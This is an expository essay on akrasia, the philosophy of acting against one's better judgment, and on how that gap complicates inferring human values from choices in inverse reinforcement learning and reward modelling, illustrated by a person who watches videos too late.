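# The gap between desire and normative reasons: akrasia and what it means for value learning

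## What a person wants, judges best and has reason to do

Akrasia, Greek for lack of self-control, is free and intentional action against one's own present judgment of what it would be best to do. Philosophers have disagreed about it since Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates denies that it ever happens. Value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research, is the attempt to infer what people value from data about them so that an AI system can act on those values. Much of this data consists of choices. If people sometimes choose what they themselves think worse, a system that infers their values from their choices will sometimes be wrong. How serious this problem is, and whether other kinds of evidence would do better, depends on how desire, judgment, reasons and action are related.

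### Dana's evenings

Dana, an invented person, has to get up at 6:30 am and judges that she should stop watching videos at 11 pm. On 8 nights in 10, she watches until 1 am. She knows how late it is, and at midnight, with another video starting, she would still say that going to bed was the better option.

What a person most wants can mean either what they desire most strongly or what they value most, a distinction Gary Watson drew in *Free Agency* (1975). At 11 pm, Dana's strongest desire is to keep watching videos, but she values her sleep more. Sometimes a person desires something without valuing it. In Watson's example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing to be said for doing it. Dana's case is milder because she sees some value in the videos, though she desires them more strongly than she values them.

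A desire is a state that disposes a person to act in some way, whether or not they approve of it. This is close to the most widely held theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) states more carefully: to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. Dana desires sleep even while she sits on the sofa, and would go to bed if the videos stopped working. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to what appears good, or to what keeps drawing a person's attention. Some philosophers identify desiring a thing with believing it good, in which case what Dana wants could differ much less from what she judges best.

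Her better judgment is her own verdict on which option is best overall. The name is misleading because "better" describes the option, not the quality of the judging. A better judgment can be hasty, ill-informed or wrong, so it can differ from what she has most reason to do. Three versions of the evening are enough to show that any two of the four things can differ.

| Version | Strongest desire | Better judgment | Most reason | What she does |
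|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual evening | watch | stop | stop | watches |
| The reluctant evening | watch | stop | stop | stops |
| The mistaken judgment | watch | stop | watch | watches |

On the reluctant evening, Dana shuts the laptop at 11 and goes to bed wishing she hadn't stopped. In the table, her strongest desire is the one whose pull she feels most, which an observer cannot see. One can instead define her strongest desire as whichever one she acts on, which would make it the desire to stop. But Watson pointed out that this definition makes "she acted on her strongest desire" trivially true, so it would not explain why she stopped.

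Dana's judgment could be mistaken. Suppose that whenever she goes to bed before one, she lies awake worrying and gets up more tired than she would have been after two hours of videos. She has never noticed this pattern, and she sincerely but wrongly judges that she should stop watching. By continuing to watch, she does what she has most reason to do without knowing it. If she followed her judgment, she would act against the balance of reasons while doing what she thought best.

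### Reasons that favour, move and explain

The word "reason" has several senses, which the example has not yet distinguished. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Dana has a normative reason to stop watching, because she has to be up at half past six, and probably a weaker one to go on, because the next video is funny. On a simple account, what she ought to do depends on the balance of reasons for and against each option.

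A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts. If Dana presses play because the next episode finishes the series, that is her motivating reason. Her desire to see the ending is not a reason on this usage, because it is a state she is in and not something she takes into account. Some facts only explain what a person does. The app starts the next video by itself, which may be a large part of why Dana is still up, but this does not count in favour of staying up and is not a consideration she acts on.

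One consideration can play more than one of these roles. When Dana does go to bed at 11 because her alarm is set for half past six, that fact both favours what she does and moves her to do it. In other cases, different considerations play the different roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, whose motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. His belief that she is unfaithful explains the killing. There is no normative reason for it, because she is faithful, and infidelity would hardly favour murder even if she were not.

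Philosophers disagree about whether facts that nobody could know affect what a person ought to do. The same entry discusses Judith Thomson's case of someone who comes home and flips a light switch that, by a freak coincidence, will burn the neighbour. The person ought to leave the switch alone given all the facts, but may flip it given what they know. Similarly, when Dana judges mistakenly, she has most reason to watch given all the facts about her sleep, but ought to stop given what she knows. The table shows what she has most reason to do given all the facts.

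### Akrasia and three things that resemble it

Dana's usual evening is a case of akrasia. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential definition in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out as three conditions: the person acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to them, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Dana would not be akratic if any of these conditions failed. If she nods off at ten to eleven and the videos play until one, she has not stayed up intentionally. If she is sitting with a sick child and believes she cannot leave the sofa, the second condition fails. And if she thinks sleep is healthier but videos are better overall, she is not acting against her judgment. In the same way, a diner can know that dry cereal is healthier than chocolate mousse and still judge the mousse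 better overall.

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, place the failure slightly earlier, in the intention. On their account, akratic people fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. In their example, which is similar to Dana's, a person reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to a conference paper.

To an observer, a change of mind looks the same as akrasia. Suppose that at five past eleven Dana decides that, after such a day, two more hours of videos really would be best. She is now acting against a judgment she used to hold, whereas akrasia requires conflict with a judgment she still holds.

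Compulsion is harder to separate from akrasia. On the usual account, which this report adopts, a person is compelled when they act on an impulse they cannot resist. Dana stops on two nights in ten, which suggests that she can resist but does not prove that she could have on each of the other eight. Gorman (2023), in *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, rejects this test and looks instead at the person's aim. A compulsive person acts on a desire in order to be rid of it. A weak-willed student who goes to a party instead of studying for an exam would, on reflection, give the party some weight. By Gorman's test, Dana is compelled only if she would give watching no weight except as a way to make the urge go away. The two tests can give different results for the same night, and philosophers have not settled on either.

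Most writers treat "weakness of will" as another name for akrasia. Richard Holton instead uses it to mean giving up too easily on a resolution made to withstand temptation (Holton 2003, *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*), and the phrase has only that meaning from here on. Dana can be akratic without being weak-willed if she never resolved to stop at 11. If she resolved at breakfast to stop at 11 but, as the hour came, persuaded herself that staying up was best, she would be weak-willed without being akratic.

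### How a system learns what someone values

An AI system whose job is to help Dana with her evenings would have to find out what counts as helping. The usual tools come from reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error. Developers supply a reward function, which gives states or actions a numerical score that represents what the system should achieve. The system tries things, receives scores, and adjusts its policy until it can't score any higher. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation, with probabilities where the agent doesn't always do the same thing. Under Dana's policy, when she is at home at 11 pm and a video is ending, she keeps watching with probability 0.8 and stops with probability 0.2.

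Later consequences count as well as immediate ones. In the standard set-up, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lay out for economists and computer scientists together, the value of a policy is the average, over whatever might happen, of the sum

$$r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \beta^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₀ is the reward for what the agent does now, r₁ is the reward for what it does at the next step, and so on. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, gives rewards less weight the later they come. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

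The reward function for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Using that score, programs that played enough games against themselves became better than any human. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, let alone for having a good evening. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, therefore starts from what people do and looks for a reward function under which those actions would make sense. It usually assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors.

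A system that had Dana's reward function could plan for an evening it had never observed, such as the night before an early flight. If it only copied her behaviour, it would put on videos until one o'clock, 8 nights in 10. Inferring preferences also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer how travellers choose between routes, trading off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

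Language models mostly learn from a different kind of choice, in which a person compares two of the model's answers to the same question and marks the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. The marks are behaviour too. If Dana asks whether five hours' sleep is enough and prefers the soothing answer to the accurate one, her mark records that preference but doesn't show whether she would defend it.

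The same behaviour can have more than one explanation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the inverse problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy the best one. For example, suppose stopping scores 0 for Dana, while watching gains her 3 points tonight and loses her 5 tomorrow through tiredness. If she discounts tomorrow by half (β = 0.5), watching scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so she should watch. If she discounts it by only a tenth (β = 0.9), watching scores 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so she should stop. But if watching gains her 6 points tonight instead of 3, she should watch even with the smaller discount, since 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Dana might therefore watch because she cares little about tomorrow or because she loves videos. She might also watch despite knowing that watching scores −1.5 by her own values.

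Dana's two early nights do not settle the matter. An agent who always took the best option would make the same choice every night unless something changed, so economists who model people this way commonly assume that a person whose choices vary is responding to something the observer cannot see. The videos may have been dull on those nights, or they may have been as good as ever and Dana managed to do what she thought best.

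A system that sees only how Dana spends her evenings must infer her values from them, and how it should help her depends on what those values are. If she loves videos, it should find her better ones, but if she is akratic, it might do more good by offering to switch off at 11.

Philosophers and economists have given four main accounts of cases like Dana's. The first is that choices reveal what a person values, so Dana's record shows that she prefers videos to sleep on most nights. The second is that people do act against their better judgment, and that on some evenings Dana fails by her own standards. The third is that reasons favour an action without compelling it, so neither her choices nor her judgment settles what she ought to do. The fourth is that a person should do what they would want after informed and careful thought, whatever they want or judge at 11 pm.

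## The view that choices show what a person values

Dana says that she values her sleep, but on 8 nights in 10 she gives up two hours of it to watch videos. Someone who thinks that choices show what a person values will trust what she does more than what she says. She can say that sleep matters without giving anything up, but she keeps staying late even though it leaves her tired the next morning. She also makes many choices, and an observer can record them without first deciding what is good for her. A friend or an app that overrules her choices for the sake of her real values has to identify those values some other way, and may end up using values that aren't hers.

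Plato's Socrates argues that people always do what they think best. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that this follows from what "ought" means. Many economists make the more modest claim that choices are all the evidence they need of what a person values.

### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says that most people believe someone can know what is best, be able to do it, and still do something else because pleasure has overcome them. They think passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. Socrates tries to show that being overcome by pleasure is an absurd explanation, given another of their beliefs.

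Socrates begins by asking why these people call some pleasures bad. They have nothing against enjoying food, drink or sex in itself, so they point to the illness and poverty that follow, which are painful. They call exercise, military service and surgery good, though painful, because these later lead to health, security and wealth, which bring pleasure or relief from pain. Socrates does not think they could name any other standard. For them, then, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and so are "bad" and "painful".

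If that is right, "pleasure" and "the good" are interchangeable. People say that a man does what he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes him. If we replace "pleasure" with "the good", the claim becomes that he does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner asking whether the good was worth the bad that came with it. It cannot have been, or the man would have made no mistake. Being overcome by pleasure therefore means accepting a larger bad in return for a smaller good, and it is hard to see why anyone who knew the size of each would do that.

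Socrates concludes that the man did not know. Someone might object that a pleasure now is different from a pleasure or pain later, but Socrates answers that they can differ only in amount, and that someone skilled at weighing them puts near and far on the same scales. Most people lack this skill, and pleasures and pains seem larger to them when they are near, just as objects look larger when they are close. An art of measurement would correct for distance. Socrates argues that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really the lack of this art, which is a kind of ignorance. Plato therefore has him say that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil".

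Dana's earlier figures, 3 points gained tonight and 5 lost tomorrow, fit this account. If tomorrow's loss looks half its real size, it seems to be only 2.5 points, so she watches. A discount factor of 0.5 would lead to the same choice, but it would describe how much she cares about tomorrow, whereas Socrates thinks the halving is a mistake that she would want someone to correct. On his view, her choice shows what she thinks best at 11 pm, which may not be what is best for her. A system based on his argument would try to help her judge the size of tomorrow's loss correctly.

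The argument depends on the premise that the good is pleasure, which Socrates invites his listeners to withdraw if they can. If sleep and comedy are good in different ways, a person can be drawn by the pleasure of one against the greater good of the other, and the exchange of names no longer produces nonsense. (Scholars still debate what Plato himself thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* records.)

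Socrates also assumes, though the dialogue gives this premise less attention, that people pursue whatever they believe will bring the most pleasure, so a correct measurement would change what they do. But just as a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, Dana may still feel drawn to the next video after she has measured it correctly. At midnight she states what seems to be the right measurement and keeps watching. Socrates has to say that she does not believe it at that moment, and his only reason for saying so is his theory.

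### Hare on what "ought" means

Hare reached nearly the same conclusion without assuming anything about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument from his books of 1952 and 1963, and with Dana's case put in, it runs as follows:

1. The function of value judgments, such as "I ought to go to bed", is to guide conduct.
2. To guide conduct, a judgment must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
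3. No statement of fact answers that question. A command to oneself does, such as "Let me go to bed."
4. So "I ought to go to bed" entails "Let me go to bed."
5. Whoever accepts a judgment accepts what it entails. Someone who says "I ought to" but rejects the command has not really accepted that they ought to.
6. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, if the time for it has come and one is physically and psychologically able.
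7. So whoever thinks that they ought to do something now, and can do it, does it.

Hare regarded the sixth step as a tautology, like saying that anyone who sincerely accepts a statement believes it. His conclusion is therefore stronger than the claim that actions are good evidence of what people think. On his view, if Dana is able to go to bed and doesn't, it follows logically that she doesn't think she ought to.

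Choices can also form a person's principles. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) imagines a man who can foresee every effect of his actions but has no principles at all. If he chooses and can say which effects led him to his choice, he has begun to act on the principle that such effects are worth choosing. If he can say only that he felt like it and might do the opposite next time, his choice is in a sense arbitrary. So Hare could accept that some of Dana's evenings show very little about her principles.

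Apparent counterexamples are common, and Hare explained them away in two ways. Some people are unable to do what they think they ought to do. His example is Medea, a figure from Greek myth who, as he reads the story, is powerless to resist her emotions. Other people use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. When Dana says at midnight that she really ought to be in bed, she may only be reporting that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so, without making a value judgment herself.

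A footnote in J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) contains the best-known reply to the first explanation. Austin is at High Table, where dessert is an ice cream bombe with exactly one segment for each person. He is tempted to take two and does, without losing control of himself, snatching at the food or wolfing it down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he writes. Austin was criticizing Plato and Aristotle, who he thought had confused giving in to temptation with losing control, but the example counts equally against Hare. Dana isn't helpless either, since Dana pauses the video to make tea and then comes back to it.

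Austin's ice cream example is a weaker objection to the inverted-commas explanation, because he says only that he might conceivably be going against his principles. A diner who privately thinks the rule of one segment each is silly is not akratic. Dana's case is harder for Hare to explain, because she is annoyed with herself in the morning, has moved the charger out of the living room, and asks her flatmate to nag her. Hare could answer that she accepts the principle by day and drops it every evening at 11. No observation would refute this answer, but he would have to discount what she says at midnight every time, only because his theory requires it.

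Hare also defended his view by arguing that if judging an action best had no special link to doing it, choosing what one thinks worst would be no odder than noticing which nearby stone is roundest and picking up a different one. But people do find akrasia odd, in a way that choosing the more expensive holiday is not. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, added that without that link, working out what is best would matter to a person's decisions only if they happened to care about it, as some people care about what is chic.

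These are good reasons for thinking that judgment normally guides action, but they do not show that it always succeeds. Hare's second step moves from saying that a judgment guides action to saying that it entails an answer, and his sixth moves from accepting that answer to acting on it. Together, the two steps rule out a judgment that guides a person but fails to produce the action. Someone who rejects either step can still agree that value judgments are for guiding conduct. Donald Davidson's theory of akrasia is the best-known attempt to keep that link between judgment and conduct while allowing for failure.

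### Preferences as economists define them

Economists arrived at a similar position for reasons of method. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it. A revealed preference is a ranking of options derived from a person's choices. In older theories, a person has preferences, perhaps for whatever gives more pleasure, and chooses accordingly. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes how revealed preference theory reverses this order, so that choice comes first and the ranking only represents it formally.

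A ranking exists only if the choices are consistent. Samuelson's axiom requires that if a person chooses x when they could have had y, they never choose y when they could have had x. Suppose tea costs £1 and cake £2, and a customer spends £10 on 6 teas and 2 cakes. She could have bought 2 teas and 4 cakes with the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week tea costs £3 and cake £1, and she spends £10 on 2 teas and 4 cakes. That is consistent, because the first basket would now cost £20. But if tea had stayed at £1 and cake had risen to £3, the second basket would have cost £14 and the first £12. If she had bought the second basket at those prices, she would have broken the axiom, because she could have afforded the first.

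If all of a person's choices fit some ranking, an economist can give each basket a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for baskets higher in the ranking. She then maximises utility by construction. Sen (1977) pointed out in *Rational Fools* that this establishes little, since an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility in this sense if they are consistent. The theory uses preferences to explain the same behaviour that defines them.

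Sen thought the theory had content because observation could refute its requirement that choices be consistent, but he thought it was difficult to test outside a laboratory. People like variety, so a different choice on a different day need not be inconsistent, and their tastes may change over time. For example, if Dana faces the same two options on each of her ten evenings, she breaks Samuelson's axiom the first time she goes to bed early. An economist can conclude that she is inconsistent, that her preferences changed, or that the options were not the same, but cannot tell from her choices alone which is true.

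Sen's main objection was that the approach presumes too little, because we can also ask people what they prefer, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to his distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's welfare affects their own, and from commitment when they choose something they expect to be worse for them than another available option, for instance because they think it right.

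Three people could have exactly Dana's record for different reasons. The first enjoys the videos more than she would enjoy being rested. The second finds them dull but has promised a friend, who made them, that she will watch the whole series. The third opens the app every evening out of habit, which influences choice in addition to Sen's three motives. Revealed preference theory gives all three the same ranking, with videos above sleep. Using that ranking to promote their welfare would serve the first person well and the other two badly. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006) quotes Sen's remark that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for distinctions between his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen complains that economists expect one ordering to represent all four.

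Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended using only choices as data against colleagues who wanted to bring in psychology and brain research. They did not deny that such research could be useful, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes. They argued from the purpose of economics, which is to study how people behave in markets and other institutions, using records of what people chose. These records don't show whether a person ought to have chosen differently, but an economist who only wants to predict demand does not need to know that. For example, an economist can forecast how much video Dana will stream next month without knowing whether she is akratic.

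The economist Schipper replied that even standard economics relies on evidence other than choices, because the theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about their own field, their defence depends on giving up the claim that choices show what is good for a person, or even what she would defend after a moment's thought. A system meant to help Dana cannot give up that claim, because it needs to know whether more video is what she values.

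### How machine learning inherited the idea

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred a reward function from behaviour that they assumed was optimal. They suggested that a machine could use this method to acquire a skill from an expert, and that a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

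The assumption that behaviour is optimal fits Dana badly. An agent who always takes the best option would switch between two options only if they were equal in value. Under this assumption, 8 late nights and 2 early ones would mean that Dana values videos and sleep equally, and so would 5 of each.

Machine learning researchers therefore usually adopt the noisily rational model, on which people choose better options more often but make random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it back to the economists' idea that preferences can be derived from choices, and criticise the field for relying on it. They find a similar assumption in recommender systems, many of which treat the item that a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user finds most rewarding. The commonest version, Boltzmann rationality, takes its name from a formula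 in physics. The probability that a person chooses option c is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\lambda U(c')}}$$

where U(c) is the expected utility of c and the sum covers all the available options. The number λ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At λ = 0 they choose completely at random, and as λ grows they come closer to taking the best option every time.

With only two options, a and b, the formula reduces to

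$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (U(a) - U(b))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from pairwise comparisons. Developers use it to train reward models. Suppose λ = 1 and a reward model gives a soothing answer 2 points and an accurate one 1 point. The formula then predicts that people will mark the soothing answer as better 73 per cent of the time. If they actually do so 80 per cent of the time, training widens the gap between the scores until the prediction matches. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 10 points to both scores would not change it.

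Economists had derived the same formula from their assumption that a person whose choices vary is responding to something unseen. Rawat and Rust show that if these unseen influences add a random amount to each option's value, and the amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities match those of the noisily rational model. To the economist, sleep was the better option for Dana on her two early nights, whereas on the noisily rational model she made a mistake on each of them. The eight late nights are not mistakes under either interpretation.

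### Dana's preference as a number

With λ = 1, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in reward gives, on Dana's record:

$$U(\text{watch}) - U(\text{stop}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

A system using this model would infer that Dana prefers watching by 1.39 points.

For some choices that kind of inference is sound. Suppose Dana can cycle to work by a quiet road or a fast one, and values the quiet road more by 1.39 points. Each morning she misjudges the traffic a little, sometimes favouring one road and sometimes the other. If her errors have the form the model assumes, she takes the quiet road on 8 mornings in 10. From her choices alone, an observer can recover both which road she prefers and by how much. Her errors favour neither road overall, so they average out, and the estimate becomes more precise with more mornings. The model allows for an occasional odd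 choice, which a model of perfect choice would not. It also predicts, plausibly, that people make more mistakes between options that are close in value and fewer when a lot is at stake. Even if the errors have a somewhat different form, the observer will usually be right about which road she prefers, though perhaps wrong about the size of the difference.

Akrasia differs from random error because it pushes Dana toward the same option every night. Suppose that by her own values watching is worth 1.5 points less than stopping, as in one of the earlier calculations. With λ = 1, the model predicts that she will watch on about 18 per cent of nights, but she watches on 80 per cent. Random error can't explain this, because under the model's assumptions a person never chooses the worse of two options more often than the better one. The model can fit the data only by assigning watching a higher value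 than stopping.

The more often she fails, the stronger her preference appears. If she watched on 9 nights in 10, the inferred difference would rise to ln 9, or about 2.20. At 99 nights in 100, it would be ln 99, or about 4.60. If someone gave in every night, the inferred preference would be infinitely strong, even if she hated giving in.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. After ten nights, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, so the system should not yet rule out that Dana prefers sleep. After 1,000 nights at the same rate, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.5. Random noise does not describe errors that go in the same direction each time, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human departures from the best choice are often systematic. For example, people misjudge small probabilities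 and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

Adjusting λ does not solve the problem. If Dana chooses less reliably, with λ = 0.5, the same record implies a difference of 2.77, and if she chooses more reliably, with λ = 2, it implies 0.69. Any positive λ implies that she values watching more. A negative λ means she tends to choose the worse option, and with λ = −1 her record implies that she values stopping more, by 1.39 points. Positive and negative values of λ can predict her 8 late nights in 10 equally well. The noisily rational model rules out negative values by assumption, and impossibility theorems show that the difficulty extends well beyond this formula.

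## The view that people act against their better judgment

Dana says that in the evenings she knows she should stop but carries on anyway, and most people would accept her account. Philosophers who accept it have to explain how this can happen if judgments about what is best normally guide action, as Hare argued. Value learning researchers who accept it need a model of how she fails, so that a system can infer her values from her choices.

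### Aristotle on knowledge that is not in use

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares the akratic person with the self-indulgent one. Both pursue the same pleasures, but the self-indulgent person thinks one should always take the pleasure at hand, while the akratic person doesn't think so and takes it anyway. So Aristotle accepts that akrasia happens, though his explanation of it is close to Socrates's.

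Aristotle points out that "know" can mean either having knowledge or using it. A sleeping doctor knows medicine but is not using that knowledge. Aristotle thinks it would be extraordinary for someone to act against knowledge they were using at the time, but he does not find it strange for someone to act against knowledge they merely had.

To act on a general belief, a person also needs a particular belief that applies it to the situation. Someone who believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this thing is sweet, will taste it at once if nothing prevents them. The akratic person has a general belief against tasting, but also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet. Appetite combines with those last two beliefs to move the body, and the person never applies the general belief against tasting. Dana's general belief is that she should stop at 11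 before an early start. If all she notices at 11 is that a funny video is about to begin, she does not apply that belief, though she still holds it.

Aristotle compares people in this condition to those who are asleep, mad or drunk. They may still say the right things without understanding them, just as a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and new students can string together phrases from a subject they don't yet understand. So what Dana says at midnight would not prove that she understands it. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was nearly right, because desire disrupts only the person's grasp of the particular situation, not their general knowledge.

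This fits the evenings when Dana loses track of time. But on her usual evening she knows the time and could work out that going to bed at one will leave her five and a half hours' sleep, whereas a drunk who is only reciting could not answer questions about the poem. Aristotle says that strong desires alter the body, and leaves it to students of nature to explain how the akratic person recovers. Without some independent sign that Dana has stopped using what she knows, Aristotle, like Hare, has to discount her words because his theory requires it.

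### Davidson's two kinds of judgment

Donald Davidson thought it certain that akratic actions occur, though he conceded that nobody could prove it. He was puzzled because two principles that he found hard to give up seem to rule them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them in nearly this form:

- P1: If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, then they will intentionally do *a* if they intentionally do either.
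- P2: If a person judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then they want to do *a* more than *b*.

Suppose Dana judges that stopping is better than watching. By P2, she wants to stop more than she wants to watch. By P1, if she intentionally does either, she stops. But she intentionally watches.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgments. The conditional judgment is that stopping is better in light of all the considerations. The unconditional, or "all-out", judgment is simply that stopping is better. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who can think that the evidence as a whole points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. P2 applies only to all-out judgments. Davidson took a person's better judgment to be the conditional one, so on his view acting against it breaks neither principle.

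In a later paper, Davidson identified intentions with all-out judgments, so Dana, who intends to watch, must judge all-out that watching is better. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone could reach such a conclusion by drawing it from only some of the considerations, such as how delicious the cake is, and leaving out its effect on their health. Davidson thought this irrational, though not contradictory, because it violates what he called the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. Dana has a reason to watch, but by her own weighing she has no adequate reason to watch rather than stop, so she can't make sense of what she is doing.

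On Davidson's theory, then, people's choices still reveal their all-out judgments. A system that inferred Dana's all-out judgments from her record would be right every night. It would go wrong only if it assumed that those judgments took account of everything she thinks relevant.

Michael Bratman's example of Sam is the standard objection. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." He has drawn the conclusion and is acting against it, which P1 and P2 together make impossible. He doesn't seem to be hesitating like Poirot. Davidson could reply that Sam has not really reached the judgment he states, but the only evidence for that is that Sam is drinking. Dana, who still says at midnight that bed is the better option,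 is in the same position.

### Mele on the strength of desires, and Watson's challenge

In *Weakness of the Will*, Alfred Mele (2005) rejects P2. He agrees that people usually decide what is best by evaluating the things they want. But the strength of a desire also depends on how close its object is, how vividly the person sees or imagines it, and where their attention goes, none of which need affect their evaluation. At 11 pm, the next video is already on Dana's screen, while she has to imagine her rested morning. She can judge correctly that the morning matters more and still feel a stronger pull from the video. Mele cites studies of people waiting for rewards, which suggest that the way a person pictures a reward both informs them about it and motivates them. Their judgment may respond mainly to the information, while their actions also depend on the motivation.

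Mele's account allows for Sam's case, but critics say it makes akrasia look too much like compulsion. If a desire can overpower a person regardless of what they think of its object, it is unclear why the resulting action should count as free.

Gary Watson had already argued in 1977 that all action against one's better judgment is unfree. Suppose someone judges that she should stop drinking but has another drink, and we ask why she didn't resist. If she chose not to, Watson says, she changed her judgment, and the case is no longer akrasia. Perhaps she made too little effort. Her judgment that it was best to stop implies that the effort was worth making, so she can't have held back because she thought otherwise. She may have underestimated how much effort she needed, but that is a different fault from akrasia. Watson concludes that she was unable to resist and, if he is right, there is no distinction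 between akrasia and compulsion.

Mele replies that a person can choose not to resist without changing their judgment. In his example, two boys, Alex and Bob, agree to become blood brothers by cutting their palms with a pocket knife. Alex judges it best to cut his palm straight away and chooses to do so. As the blade comes close to his skin, he stops on purpose. He has abandoned his choice, but he still thinks it would be best to cut his palm, and he is upset with himself for chickening out. Soon afterwards he tries again without looking, and succeeds. Watson would need to show that this story is incoherent, and Mele finds no argument for that in Watson's paper.

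Mele also denies that people are usually helpless against temptation. They can turn their attention away from it, promise themselves a reward for resisting, or picture a slice of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco. Dana could have closed the laptop at 10:55, before the next video tempted her. Watson could still ask why she did not use an ability she had. Michael Smith, in *Rational Capacities*, answers by distinguishing a person who lacks a rational capacity from one who has it but fails to exercise it. Someone who knows a phone number, for example, can fail to recall it one morning without having lost the ability to recall it. Smith grants Watson, however, that an unexercised capacity is harder to understand than it seems. Gorman's test doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns the person's aim.

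These replies show that Watson has not ruled out free action against one's better judgment, but an observer still couldn't use them to tell whether Dana could have stopped on a particular night. Whether she could have stopped matters a great deal for blaming her but less for learning what she values, because either way her watching would be poor evidence that she thought it best.

### Holton on resolutions and Schapiro on giving up deliberation

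Another of Mele's characters, a smoker called Joe, concludes on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit by midnight. When his partner asks whether that is his resolution, he says not yet, because he still has to decide to quit. Richard Holton holds that what people ordinarily call weakness of will concerns this decision rather than the judgment about what is best.

Holton points out in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that breaking a resolution is not always weak-willed. Suppose someone who is curious about thirst resolves to drink nothing for two days, but is desperate for water after one. Carrying on would be merely stubborn. Weakness of will is therefore the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution. To tell whether Dana was weak-willed, an observer who knew everything she had resolved and done would still have to judge whether she should have kept her resolution.

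Holton also argues that people keep resolutions through willpower, a separate faculty that affects what they do independently of the strength of their desires and intentions. Another explanation is that they also desire to be resolute, and that this desire is sometimes the strongest. Holton thinks this misdescribes the experience, because keeping a resolution usually feels like an effort. People who act against their inclinations in experiments also show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse. If he is right, Dana may have gone to bed early on two nights because she exerted herself, even though her desire for sleep was no stronger than usual.

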